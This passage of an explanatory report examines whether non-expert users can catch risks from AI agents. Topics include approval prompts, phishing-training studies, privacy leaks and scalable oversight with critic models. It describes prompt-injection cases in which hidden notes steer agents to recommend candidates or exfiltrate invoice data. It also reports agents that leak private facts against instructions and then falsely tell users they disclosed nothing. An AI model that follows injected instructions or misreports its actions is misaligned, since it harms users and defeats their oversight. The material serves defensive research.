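Stating the limits at the start also kept the agents from proposing forbidden actions. When they repeated all the tasks with the added sentences, they proposed none in 384 runs. Yan's participants got worse results from their rules, probably because each of the added sentences was specific to the task and settled whether an action was allowed instead of leaving that decision for later. But the researchers had written the sentences from the answer key. Ordinary users would have to think of the limits themselves, and people often notice a limit only when somebody crosses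 it. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent changed other projects too.

### Showing what an action would lead to

Users most need better information when an attacker is influencing the agent. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with compromised agents. In one task, a hidden note in a job application influenced which candidate the agent recommended. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, although 75.3% had felt confident that they could recognise AI risks. IT experts were often more easily deceived, because they trusted the agent's working process and paid less attention to its output. Li and colleagues conclude that an effective warning must interrupt the user's work and be easy to check.

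*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a better approval prompt can help. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request alone that sending the file would break their instruction.

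Eighty volunteers each saw one of four prompt designs, with 20 people per design. The plain prompt briefly described the action. The second design added the exact technical details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log, but linked the relevant events and showed their combined consequence. In the example, it showed that the attachment came from the raw invoice data and would go to the auditor. The user had to decide whether that was allowed.

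Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The last column of the table applies the formula for the risk that remains after review, assuming that 5% of requests are unsafe.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Share of approved requests that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 3.1% |
| With technical details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 2.5% |
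| With instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.9% |
| With linked consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.5% |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the plain prompt and the full log, and by another 8.3 points when the prompt linked the events. The second difference could be due to chance. After adjustment, it was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. People took a median of 33 seconds per decision with the linked version, compared with 39 with the log.

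In 1,000 requests, 50 of them unsafe, users would approve about 12 unsafe requests with the linked version, compared with 28 with the plain prompt. This would reduce the share of approved requests that are unsafe from 3.1% to 1.5%. Users would also refuse about 135 legitimate requests instead of 79 and, at the median speeds, spend about nine hours on the decisions instead of four and a half. The extra time and refusals may be justified for payments and customer records, but not for renaming files. Both percentages are probably too low, because people tend to miss a larger share of unsafe cases when those cases are rare, and half the requests in the experiment were unsafe.

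For the malicious support ticket, a prompt of this kind could show the user that the agent is about to copy private customer data to a place where the ticket's writer can read it, instead of showing only a database query. Even the practice owner would know to refuse that. But the warning would appear only if the software behind the prompt had traced the data correctly. In a separate test by Hossain and colleagues, their software missed 13 of 120 violations, so a user who relied on it would sometimes approve an unsafe action without any warning.

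## What does phishing research show about training people to spot danger?

If users approve dangerous commands because they don't know what to look for, an obvious remedy is to teach them. Employers have tried this for about twenty years with phishing, in which an attacker poses as a trustworthy sender to get someone to open a link, reveal a password or run a file. Spotting phishing resembles reviewing AI output, because ordinary employees have to recognise a technical deception while trying to get something else done. Many employers also measure how well their staff do this by sending them simulated phishing emails and counting who falls for them.

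Two kinds of training are common. Annual courses teach security through videos and quizzes. Embedded training shows employees a lesson immediately after they click the link in a simulated phishing email.

### An experiment with 19,500 hospital employees

The most detailed test of both kinds took place in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses the results for more than 19,500 employees. The organisation randomly assigned the employees to five groups of about 3,950 and sent each person one simulated phishing email a month for eight months, using ten different emails in all. When people in the control group clicked the link, they saw only an error page. In the other four groups, the link led to a lesson, which was either a page to read or a set of questions to answer.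 Two of these groups got general advice, and two got advice about the email they had just fallen for.

Some emails fooled far more people than others. A link to reset an Outlook password was clicked by 1.8% of recipients, while one about a change to the vacation policy was clicked by 30.8%. An employer that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in December would see failures fall by 94% even if nobody had learned anything, and could wrongly credit its training. The control group prevents this mistake because its members received the same emails in the same months as everyone else.

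| Subject of the email | Clicked in the control group | Clicked in the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Across all ten emails, the control group's click rate was about 13.8%, and the trained groups' rate was on average 1.7 percentage points lower. The difference is statistically significant, so the training probably had some effect, but it would do little to protect an organisation. If an attacker sent such an email to 20 employees who decided independently, the chance of at least one click would be about 95% without training and 92% with it. Over the eight months, 56% of the employees clicked at least once, and hundreds of them first clicked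 on the eighth email.

The annual course did no better. Employees who had completed it within the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue to repeat it. Every employee had to take the course, so the study had no comparison group of people who had never taken it. But if the course taught a useful skill that faded with time, recent participants should have clicked less often.

### Who finished the lesson?

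Embedded training reaches only the people who click a simulated phishing link, and most of them ignored it. Depending on the type of lesson, between 37% and 51% of visits to the training page lasted zero seconds, although software that blocks the timer may account for some of these. More than three quarters of visits lasted less than a minute, and employees completed only 24% of the lessons.

Employees who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later phishing email than those who were offered such a lesson but didn't finish one. However, employees chose whether to finish. Those patient enough to answer a series of questions about phishing may also read their email carefully, and they might have improved just as much without the lesson.

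Ho and colleagues argue against this explanation. If conscientiousness alone produced the difference, people who completed the reading-only lessons should also have done better, but they didn't. That is some evidence that the interactive lessons taught people something. But people had to answer every question to finish an interactive lesson, while they could finish a reading-only lesson by scrolling to the end and pressing a button, so those who finished the interactive lessons may have been more careful to begin with. An experiment could settle this by randomly choosing who must finish. Even if the interactive lesson caused the entire difference and everybody completed it, the click rate for the vacation email would fall only from about 31% to 26%.

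### Results from other organisations

An earlier field study found that embedded training made employees more likely to fall for phishing. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months, and each received eight simulated phishing emails. A randomly chosen half saw a training page, which they did not have to read, whenever they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half, and went on to do something dangerous, such as entering a password, 2,730 times, compared with 2,155. The page may have given people a false sense of security, since 43% of the survey respondents who remembered it said it had made them feel safe. Only 151 people completed the survey, so this explanation is tentative.

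*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in older records from 19,341 university employees. After clicking on one test email and seeing the lesson, people clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who hadn't clicked. Most of that gap arose because some people are consistently more prone to click. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimate that a click followed by a lesson raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They can't separate the effect of the lesson from that of the click itself, but the lesson's content seemed to matter. Pages that urged people to report suspicious emails largely removed the effect, while pages that pointed out the warning signs in the email slightly increased it.

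When embedded training helps, it may do so by reminding employees that phishing exists rather than by teaching them. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, 2024) attributes the benefit to this periodic reminder, because employees rarely read the training material. Ho and colleagues report that employees in Lain's study who got training did no better than those who only got an email warning of consequences if they failed again. Reminders don't always produce a measurable benefit, though. When Yeng (2026) primed hospital staff before a phishing test, they clicked less often, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

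*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports a study of 12,511 employees at an American financial technology company. Some took a lecture course, some took the same course with exercises, and a control group had no training until after the test. The trained employees clicked 10.5% of the time and the control group 9.8%. The title overstates this result, because the control group had only 462 members. By a rough calculation, the data fit anything from a benefit of two percentage points to a harm of three and a half, which includes the small benefit at the hospital. There were also signs that training helped with the most convincing emails and did harm with the easiest ones.

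The main contrary finding comes from *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, in which Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 European companies for a year. Employees who fell for a test email had to complete a short course before they could go back to work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter. But the study had no untrained group, and failure rates varied as much between its emails as between the hospital's, from zero to 36%. The decline could therefore reflect a different mix of emails. Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of the people who failed once didn't fail again. But someone who learned nothing and failed at the study's average rate of 5.1% would still have a 77% chance of passing five more test emails.

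Companies that sell training report much larger benefits. *Security awareness training can curb phishing* (Davison, 2026) relays a claim from the vendor KnowBe4 that organisations in Africa can reduce susceptibility by 79% after one year of consistent training. KnowBe4's report draws on 42 million simulated emails, but a large sample doesn't solve the problem that the vacation and password emails illustrate. The company also supplied the annual course at UC San Diego Health.

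All these studies rely mainly on clicks, which are an imperfect measure of harm. Someone who clicks may still refuse to enter a password, and someone who doesn't click may never have opened the email, so the share of people who avoid the link doesn't measure how many spotted the attack. Townsend (2026), in *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, reports on an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that makes the case for also measuring leaked passwords and staff reports. Better measures might make training look more effective. Measured by clicks, the effect of training in the controlled field studies ranges from a small benefit to some harm.

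### Do the warning signs still exist?

Anti-phishing training has traditionally taught people to look for spelling mistakes, odd formatting, suspicious links and requests that don't fit their work. The Phish Scale, a rating system from the US standards agency NIST, uses such features to grade how hard an email is to recognise as phishing. An email is hard if it has few visible errors and its story fits the recipient's job. Rozema and Davis found that the scale predicted behaviour far better than training did, with click rates of 7.0% for easy emails, 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones.

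AI makes it easy to write phishing emails that are hard to spot. A language model makes few spelling mistakes and can tailor the story to the recipient if it has some information about them. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), researchers had AI models write phishing emails based on people's public social media posts and compared them with 3,937 targeted phishing emails from a reporting service. The AI-written emails scored between 75% and 92% for personalisation, while the reported ones scored 8.6%. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the best real emails may fool their recipients and never be reported.

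*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 9,000 people at a large university, in which AI-written emails that seemed to come from inside the university worked as well as emails written by communications professionals. Microsoft reported a click rate of 54% for AI-automated phishing in 2025, which it described as a 4.5-fold increase. This figure can't be compared directly with the hospital's, because click rates depend heavily on the email and the recipients.

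Some familiar warning signs may have been weak even without AI. In the study by Tóth and colleagues, emails that were urgent or invoked authority were no more successful than others, but emails that appealed to helpfulness or appeared to come from a colleague were slightly more successful. An employee who had learned to distrust only threats and deadlines would not have been watching for these more successful emails.

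The web address behind a link is a more durable clue, because better wording in a message doesn't change where the link leads. But attackers register addresses that look almost the same as a bank's, and few people check every character, while software can compare two addresses exactly.

### One report can protect many people

Employees are more useful when only some of them need to spot an attack. Lain and colleagues gave staff a button for reporting suspicious emails, and staff reported them at a steady rate for all 15 months. About a tenth of the reports on simulated emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The researchers estimate from these figures that if an attack reached 100 employees, 8 to 25 would report it, and at least one would very probably do so within five minutes.

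Employees also reported 918 real phishing emails in the last five months. The researchers searched for similar messages and linked these reports to 252 large campaigns totaling 28,830 emails, about 31 for every report. The security team could have blocked or removed many of these emails before anyone else opened them.

False alarms did little damage in this system. Of 7,191 reports about emails that weren't part of the test, 3,531 concerned harmless messages. That would be too many if every report blocked an email, but software sorted the reports first and left the company's specialists with about one and a half reports a day. Employees could report anything that seemed odd without being sure.

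People don't always report a phishing email before someone clicks on it. Rozema and Davis found that the first report came before the first click for nine of 17 test emails, typically by about half an hour, so the company would have had to react quickly to benefit. Training made no significant difference to this timing either.

Employees also respond to warnings from software. Lain and colleagues showed a third of their participants a short warning above each simulated phishing email, a third a longer warning that listed reasons for suspicion, and the rest no warning. The group without warnings clicked 3,964 times, the group with short warnings 1,427 times and the group with longer warnings 1,289 times. The short warning cut clicks by 64%, and adding reasons made no significant difference. This result is relevant when vendors propose detailed explanations to help reviewers. But the company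 put these warnings only on simulated phishing emails. A real filter would also flag harmless messages, and people might learn to ignore it.

### Signing in without having to judge the site

The most effective defence against stolen passwords is to stop relying on people to recognise a fake login page. A passkey is a digital credential that replaces the password and works only on the website for which the user created it. It can be stored on a phone or computer, or on a hardware key, a small device that the user plugs in or holds against a phone. It works as follows:

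1. When the user sets up a passkey, the device creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key, gives the public key to the website, and records the website's address with the pair.
2. When the user wants to sign in, the website sends a random number called a challenge.
3. The browser checks the address of the page that is asking, and offers only a passkey recorded for that address.
4. The user approves with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. The device then uses the private key to sign a message that covers both the challenge and the address.
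5. The website checks the signature with the public key and lets the user in only if the challenge and the address are correct.

Suppose an attacker builds a perfect copy of a bank's login page at an address that differs by one letter. The copy may fool the user, but the browser finds no passkey for that address, and the user has no password to type in. Even if the attacker relayed a real login challenge from the bank, the browser would still look for a passkey that matches the fake page's address. By contrast, a user can type a texted code into the fake page, and the attacker can enter it on the real one seconds later.

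Password managers that fill in passwords only on the correct site offer some of the same protection, although a determined user can still copy the password by hand. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* recommends password managers and two-factor sign-in as better investments than training. Ho and colleagues specifically favour hardware for the second factor, but note that it has its own usability problems.

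Passkeys remove only one judgement. They don't stop an employee from paying a fake invoice or installing malicious software, and they protect an account poorly if the website still accepts a password or its helpdesk will reset access for a persuasive caller. Many companies don't require even weaker forms of extra protection. *‘The gap was not the awareness’* (Sataua, 2026) reports a survey in which nearly a quarter of security professionals said that multi-factor sign-in, which requires something besides a password, was optional at their company. In the same survey, 44% said that an AI-driven phishing attack had got through in the past year.

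### How far does the comparison with AI output hold?

Recognising a phishing email is in some ways easier than reviewing code. The evidence is usually on the screen or one click away, and a short lesson can cover what an employee needs to know. The physiotherapy practice's owner would have to learn much more to judge database rules. If lessons barely help people spot phishing, a few pages of security advice in an app builder are unlikely to make its users competent to review code, and the same doubt applies to legal duties to promote AI literacy.

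Training may still work better for people who want to learn than it did in the phishing studies. Employees see an embedded lesson in the middle of other work, just after an embarrassing mistake. Someone building an app for their own customers has chosen the task and may have more patience. A reminder may also be enough for people who already have the relevant knowledge, as it was for some programmers who reviewed code with planted flaws.

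Phishers change tactics when one stops working. Ordinary mistakes in AI-written code don't adapt to the reviewer, so a lesson about missing access rules could stay useful for longer than one about bad spelling in phishing emails. This advantage disappears with prompt injection, where an attacker again chooses what the user sees.

Flaws in AI output are also much more common than phishing emails in a typical inbox, and people are less likely to overlook things they encounter often. In this respect, training people to review AI output could probably achieve more than phishing research suggests.

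But a high base rate of flaws is also a reason to fix the tool that produces them. Employers train their staff partly because they can't control the people who write phishing emails. The company behind an app builder can change the product's default settings and the code it generates, so it has less excuse for relying on its customers to spot flaws.

Reporting would work only partly for AI-generated code. It works for phishing because many people receive the same email, so only one alert colleague needs to report it. The practice owner's code may be unlike anyone else's, and the owner may be the only person who ever reviews it. But if a tool makes the same mistake in thousands of apps, one competent user could alert the vendor, which could then fix it for everyone.

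Passkeys work against phishing because the website's address is enough to tell whether a site is genuine, and a browser can check the address without error. Software can check just as reliably whether strangers can read the practice's customer table, but not whether the owner wants them to.

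## Do users notice when an assistant gives away private data?

Non-experts should be better at checking for leaks of private data than at checking database rules. They don't need to read code to see that a message mentions a patient's operation, and the sender often knows better than any specialist whether the patient would mind. But users can only judge what they see. When they paste data into a chatbot, they see everything they hand over. When an assistant drafts a message for approval, the private detail is on the screen, but users have to notice it among the other details. An agent can also give data away through an action that it never shows the user.

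### Data that users paste into a chatbot

Denmark's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, has received many reports of employees who broke their organisation's rules by uploading documents with personal data to public AI tools or pasting such data into them. Most of the organisations had guidelines and had tried to make staff aware of them, according to the authority's *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026). The authority concludes that such measures are often not enough on their own.

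B.T.'s *Tilsyn ser flere sager om deling af personoplysninger med AI* (2026) records at least 77 reports of personal data shared with AI between early 2024 and October 2026, 49 of them in 2026. The data included national identity numbers and health information. In one case, an employee of an after-school club gave ChatGPT photos of the children to make funny football pictures for the World Cup. The increase may partly reflect wider use of AI or more diligent reporting. The figures don't show how many employees failed to recognise personal data and how many knew the rule and ignored it.

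A single upload can expose many people. In March 2025, a temporary worker for an Australian state agency uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT about flood victims who had applied for help with their homes. iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* reports that the spreadsheet had over 12,000 rows, and the NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach* confirms that the breach affected 2,031 people. The Dutch city of Eindhoven learned of its employees' uploads in 2025 by sampling its outgoing traffic. Illingworth (2026), in *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?*, relays Dutch news reports that staff had uploaded more than 1,000 documents in one month. The city asked OpenAI to delete the files but had received no confirmation by June 2026.

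Even the head of a cybersecurity agency may upload sensitive files. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* summarises a Politico report that Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uploaded government contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. The uploads set off automated security alerts and led to a Department of Homeland Security review.

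The documents were sensitive but not classified. CISA replied that Gottumukkala, its acting director, had permission to use ChatGPT and that the use was "short-term and limited" (Hansen, *CISA confirms acting director used ChatGPT under short term exception*). CISA dates the last use to mid-July, while Politico reported alerts as late as August. In a letter to Gottumukkala, US senator Grassley (2026) requested a list of the documents and asked whether anyone had tried to have OpenAI remove them. If CISA's account is right, the acting director may have knowingly taken an authorised risk, in which case closer attention would not have changed the outcome.

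Users can also see the data without knowing who will be able to read it. *Claude-samtaler ble søkbare for alle* (Mehammer, 2026) reports that conversations people had shared from the chatbot Claude appeared in web searches in July 2026. Norway's data protection authority said the company behind Claude should have foreseen this risk.

### When a true and polite detail is a leak

Suppose the owner of the physiotherapy practice uses an assistant that can read the practice's calendar and email. A patient asks for an earlier appointment, and the assistant drafts this reply:

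> Dear Ms Keller, a slot has opened up on Thursday at 3 pm, as Mr Brandt is having his knee operation that day. Shall I book it for you? Kind regards

Everything in the message is true, and the remark about Mr Brandt seems relevant because it explains why the slot is free. An owner who checks the name, day and time will find no mistake. But Ms Keller has now learned about another patient's operation, which she didn't need to know about to book the appointment.

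The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity explains what is wrong with the message. Passing on information is wrong if it breaks the norms of the setting in which it was shared. Judging a disclosure therefore requires knowing who is sending what kind of information about whom, to whom, and on what terms the sender received it. Mr Brandt told the practice about the operation so that it could plan his treatment. Sending the same sentence to his surgeon would fit that purpose but sending it to another patient does not, and a list of sensitive words could not distinguish the two.

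Norms are not always clear, and people disagree about them. Some patients, for example, would not mind if everyone in the waiting room heard about their knee problem. The owner can use the theory to identify the right questions, but somebody who knows the people involved may still have to answer them.

AI agents often leak private data in tests. *Capable but Careless* (2026) introduces *AgentCIBench*, a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks involving personal data from several apps. Of the 15 agents tested, 12 leaked information in more than half of the scenarios. The researchers used other AI agents to search for suitable scenarios, so the results may overstate how often agents leak in ordinary use.

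### An experiment with 300 people

Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) tested whether users notice such leaks in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*. They asked 300 adults in the United States to compare an AI agent's message with one they had written themselves, and gave each of six invented scenarios to a different group of 50. They excluded another 167 responses, for example because people answered too quickly or couldn't relate to the situation.

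| Task | What the agent's draft gave away | Harmful details disclosed in people's own drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Tell colleagues how life is going | The user's money problems | 42% |
| Post about a trip on Facebook | Flight and hotel details | 23% |
| Help a friend who is applying for a job | The hospitalisation of a rival candidate's father | 3% |
| Post as a therapist about a treatment | A named patient's recovery from substance use | 21% |
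| Tell one's mother about work | Confidential company plans | 3% |
| Post as a book editor about literary news | Inside information about a new book | 2% |

Participants first read the background material, such as notes or emails, and wrote their own message. They then read the agent's draft and said whether they preferred it, preferred their own or found both good. The survey had not mentioned privacy until then. Zhang and colleagues had chosen agent drafts that contained every detail marked as sensitive in the dataset they used for the scenarios.

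Participants rated these details only afterwards, judging how harmful it would be to disclose each one. The question specified the type of information, who would receive it and whose privacy was at stake. A disclosure counted as harmful if the participant rated it at least "somewhat harmful". Each participant's score was the share of these harmful details that their preferred message contained, or zero if they rated none as harmful.

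Zhang and colleagues report that the average score was 15.7% in people's own drafts and rose to 55.0% once people had chosen between the drafts. The 55.0% figure counts "both are good" as accepting the agent's draft, which is reasonable because an agent would normally send its draft if the user didn't object. The score was 38.4% when only a preference for the agent's draft counted as accepting it.

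The 55.0% figure seems too high by the study's own definition. Of the 144 people who accepted the agent's draft, 58 rated nothing as harmful, so they should score zero, and the other 86 would score 100%. Even if the remaining participants had made all the harmful disclosures found in the whole sample's own drafts, the average could not exceed about 44%. Zhang and colleagues' results for different groups of participants imply about 35%. Scoring the 58 as 100% would bring the average to about 55%, which may explain the published figure. Harmful disclosure still more than doubled if it rose from 16% to 35%.

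### Did people overlook the leak or not mind it?

Zhang and colleagues clustered participants by their choices, their reasons, their trust in the agent and what they considered harmful. This produced six groups and left out four people.

| People | Draft they accepted | Later rated something as harmful | Main reason for their choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | Their own | Yes | Privacy |
| 38 | Their own | Yes | Personal voice |
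| 22 | Their own | No | Personal voice |
| 64 | The agent's, or both | Yes | Usefulness |
| 58 | The agent's, or both | No | Usefulness |
| 29 | Varied | Yes | Varied |

The 64 people who accepted the agent's draft and later called part of it harmful are the clearest cases of failure to notice. Fifty of them had left all the harmful details out of their own messages. More than half of the 64 praised the agent's draft for being more detailed, so the extra information may have made the leak look like good work. A few may have noticed the private details and decided that the better message was worth disclosing them. The explicit privacy questions may also have made some details seem worse than they otherwise would have.

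The 58 who saw no harm even when asked were willing to share the information. The group of 29 had already put the details they later called harmful into their own drafts, so the agent didn't make their disclosure worse. So fewer than half of the 144 people who accepted the agent's draft clearly failed to notice something they would have objected to.

The number of accepted drafts understates how many people overlooked the leak. The 38 people who rejected the agent's draft because it didn't sound like them also gave no sign of noticing the private details. Zhang and colleagues warn that such people may accept a similar leak once agents write more like them. Of the 216 people in the six groups who considered some disclosure harmful, only 85 (39%) were in the group that rejected the agent's draft over privacy.

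All the agent's drafts contained sensitive details, so the experiment cannot measure an actual false alarm rate. A rough substitute is how often people rejected drafts in which they saw no harm. The group sizes imply that 28% of these people rejected the agent's draft and kept their own, compared with about 60% of those who later saw harm. People's choices were therefore somewhat related to the harm they reported, although those who had rejected a draft may have rated it more harshly afterwards to justify their decision.

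Participants may have done better than real users because writing their own message first gave them something to compare with the agent's. But the friends and employers were invented, and people may be more careful with real ones. The drafts came from older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models may leak less often, but people won't necessarily be better at noticing the leaks that remain.

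A user's willingness to share information about somebody else does not show that sharing it is harmless. In the therapist scenario, 32% to 50% of participants, depending on the detail, considered it harmful to disclose information about the patient's recovery, while 84% objected to posting their own flight details. The study would not count the post as a leak if the therapist saw no harm in it, though the patient might disagree.

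### Leaks that never appear on the screen

If a user sees the same thing whether or not an agent gives data away, we can't learn anything about the risk from the user's approval, just as we couldn't learn from the practice owner's approval that the customer table was open.

In September 2024, an AI transcription tool joined and recorded an online meeting of doctors at an Ontario hospital. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025) describes the recording as inadvertent. A doctor who had left the hospital in 2023 was still on the invitation list and had installed the tool on a personal device, where it found the meeting in the doctor's calendar. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI bot sends confidential info to Ontario hospital patients*, nobody noticed the breach until the tool sent an email with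 a summary and access to the transcript.

An agent can reveal a secret without sending any text about it. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2026) tested agents that browse the web for a user. In one task, an agent looks up the user's role in a trade union and then registers the user for a community event on another site. It can register the user through the union or choose "Continue without an organization", and both options work equally well. If it chooses the union, that choice reveals the user's membership to the event site.

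The user had told the agents not to reveal personal details to any website. In the 7,630 sessions in which an agent had learned a private fact, it still chose the option that revealed the fact 61.1% of the time. Agents that had learned a different fact chose the same option only 1.2% of the time, so a general preference for certain options can't explain the result. Agents rarely revealed where users had bank accounts or health records, but often revealed their occupation or subscription level. The websites were simple and built for the test, so rates on real sites may differ.

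The agent's closing report would often have misled a user who relied on it. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent told the user that it had disclosed no personal details. The site's access log recorded the disclosure, but users don't normally see such logs. A prompt that showed what a click would reveal could give users a chance to object.

Sometimes the evidence is available but the user checks the wrong thing. An employee of Bee Cheng Hiang, a Singaporean food company, used an AI tool to write a program for sending marketing emails in batches. *Bee Cheng Hiang customers' e-mail addresses exposed* (Chee, 2026) reports that the emails showed each recipient the addresses of up to 1,000 customers and exposed more than 95,000 addresses in all. The employee tested the program by reading the activity logs but did not look at the content of the test email. Someone who could not program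 might still have found the flaw by opening that email and checking whose addresses were visible.

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) attributed the breach to human error because the employee's instructions didn't tell the tool to hide the addresses. The company was responsible for testing the program. But a competent programmer would hide each customer's address from the others without being told, and users can reasonably expect the same of a coding tool.

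### What data loss prevention software can block

After the breach, Bee Cheng Hiang promised to introduce software that blocks mass emails with several addresses in one field. This is a simple form of data loss prevention, which checks data as it leaves a computer or network. More general products usually combine several ways of recognising sensitive data:

- They look for patterns, such as the digits of a payment card. The last digit of a card number is a check digit calculated from the others, which lets the software rule out about nine in ten random numbers of the right length.
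- They compare outgoing text with fingerprints of known files or customer records, so they can recognise a copied passage without storing the original.
- They read labels, such as "confidential", that someone has attached to a document.
- They use AI models trained to recognise kinds of documents, such as contracts or medical reports.

The software then applies rules about the sender, the destination and the amount of data, and either records the transfer, warns the user or blocks it. A rule might allow an email with one customer's address but block a list of 500. The software would easily detect a spreadsheet with thousands of rows about flood victims being sent from a monitored computer to a public chatbot.

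The reply to Ms Keller would be much harder to catch. It contains no identity number or copied document, and a practice could hardly work if its software blocked every email that named a patient. A rule that checks only text would also miss the photos of the children. Software on the employer's network may not detect what staff do on their own phones. An agent that registers a user through a trade union sends an ordinary click. Stricter rules would stop more leaks, but they would also block more legitimate messages.

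Regulators want organisations to rely less on employees' care. Datatilsynet wants organisations that handle a lot of personal data to add technical protections to their guidelines where possible, and to check that these work, for example by logging AI use and making spot checks. In a case that didn't involve AI, an employee of a Singaporean property company sent an email in error despite data protection training. PDPC's *Voluntary Undertaking by Asia Properties & Assets Consultancy Pte Ltd* concludes that organisations "cannot merely rely on the diligence of individual employees to safeguard personal data".

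Software can't replace the user entirely, because some of the relevant facts aren't in any file. It might match Mr Brandt's and Ms Keller's names to the patient list, but the files wouldn't show that the two are a couple and that he has asked the practice to plan their appointments around his operation. They also wouldn't show that a friend mentioned a parent's heart attack in confidence, or that a colleague's pregnancy is still a secret.

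Users are more likely to apply this knowledge when something draws their attention to the detail. The 64 people in the experiment who accepted a leak and later called it harmful had the same facts both times, but the second time, the question named the information, the recipient and the person affected. An assistant could ask the practice owner whether Mr Brandt would mind Ms Keller knowing about his operation. It would first have to recognise that the detail might be sensitive, and general norms don't always show this. About a fifth of the participants also marked as harmful some details that weren't on the dataset's list.

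## Can explanations and AI critics make a non-expert a competent reviewer?

A question about Mr Brandt's operation helps the practice owner because it points to the detail that matters, and an AI reviewer could do the same for code. The owner would never find the missing access rules by reading the program, but if a reviewer reported that strangers could read every patient's phone number, the owner would know at once that this was wrong. People can often recognise an answer they could not have found, such as the solution to a crossword clue. If they can recognise security flaws in the same way, a user with a good AI critic could review code without a specialist's knowledge.

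### Supervising work beyond one's own skill

AI researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. In the study, people answered difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. They did substantially better than people working alone, and better than the assistant alone.

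Most of this research is meant for AI companies, which train models on people's ratings and need those ratings to be accurate. But a user who must decide whether an app is safe to publish has the same problem and could use the same methods.

In the simplest method, critique, a second AI model receives the request and the answer, quotes the parts it flags as faulty and explains why. The user then checks these comments instead of searching the whole program.

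In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers. Each tries to expose mistakes in the other's arguments, and after a few rounds a person decides which is right. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one against an opponent who understands the subject.

Another approach is to break a hard question into parts that are easier to check. The practice owner can't answer "Is this app secure?" but can say who should be able to read each table, and software can test who actually can. Someone still has to check that the list of smaller questions is complete. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a related method, in which two AI advisers settle their disagreements step by step and a less capable AI model judges the result. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this method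 than with debate, while stronger judges did slightly worse. A weak judge may find it easier to check a series of small steps than to choose between two sophisticated arguments. But the judge gets no warning if both advisers make the same mistake, because they have no disagreement to resolve.

### OpenAI's code critics

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, is the best-known test of critiques on code. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find faults in ChatGPT's answers. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded them, so the researchers knew what a reviewer should find. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python programming experience, then reviewed the code, spending a median of about 50 minutes on each review.

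CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both found substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues think this is mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews. The contractors also sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for instance of a particular software library, and some bugs were hard to spot.

Some contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. Their reviews were more thorough than those of contractors working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. The contractors helped mainly by removing invented bugs and trivial complaints, which were much more common in CriticGPT's reviews than in human ones.

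These contractors could read the code, run it and look things up, so the experiment doesn't show that a non-programmer could tell a real bug from an invented one. It also used only short pieces of code.

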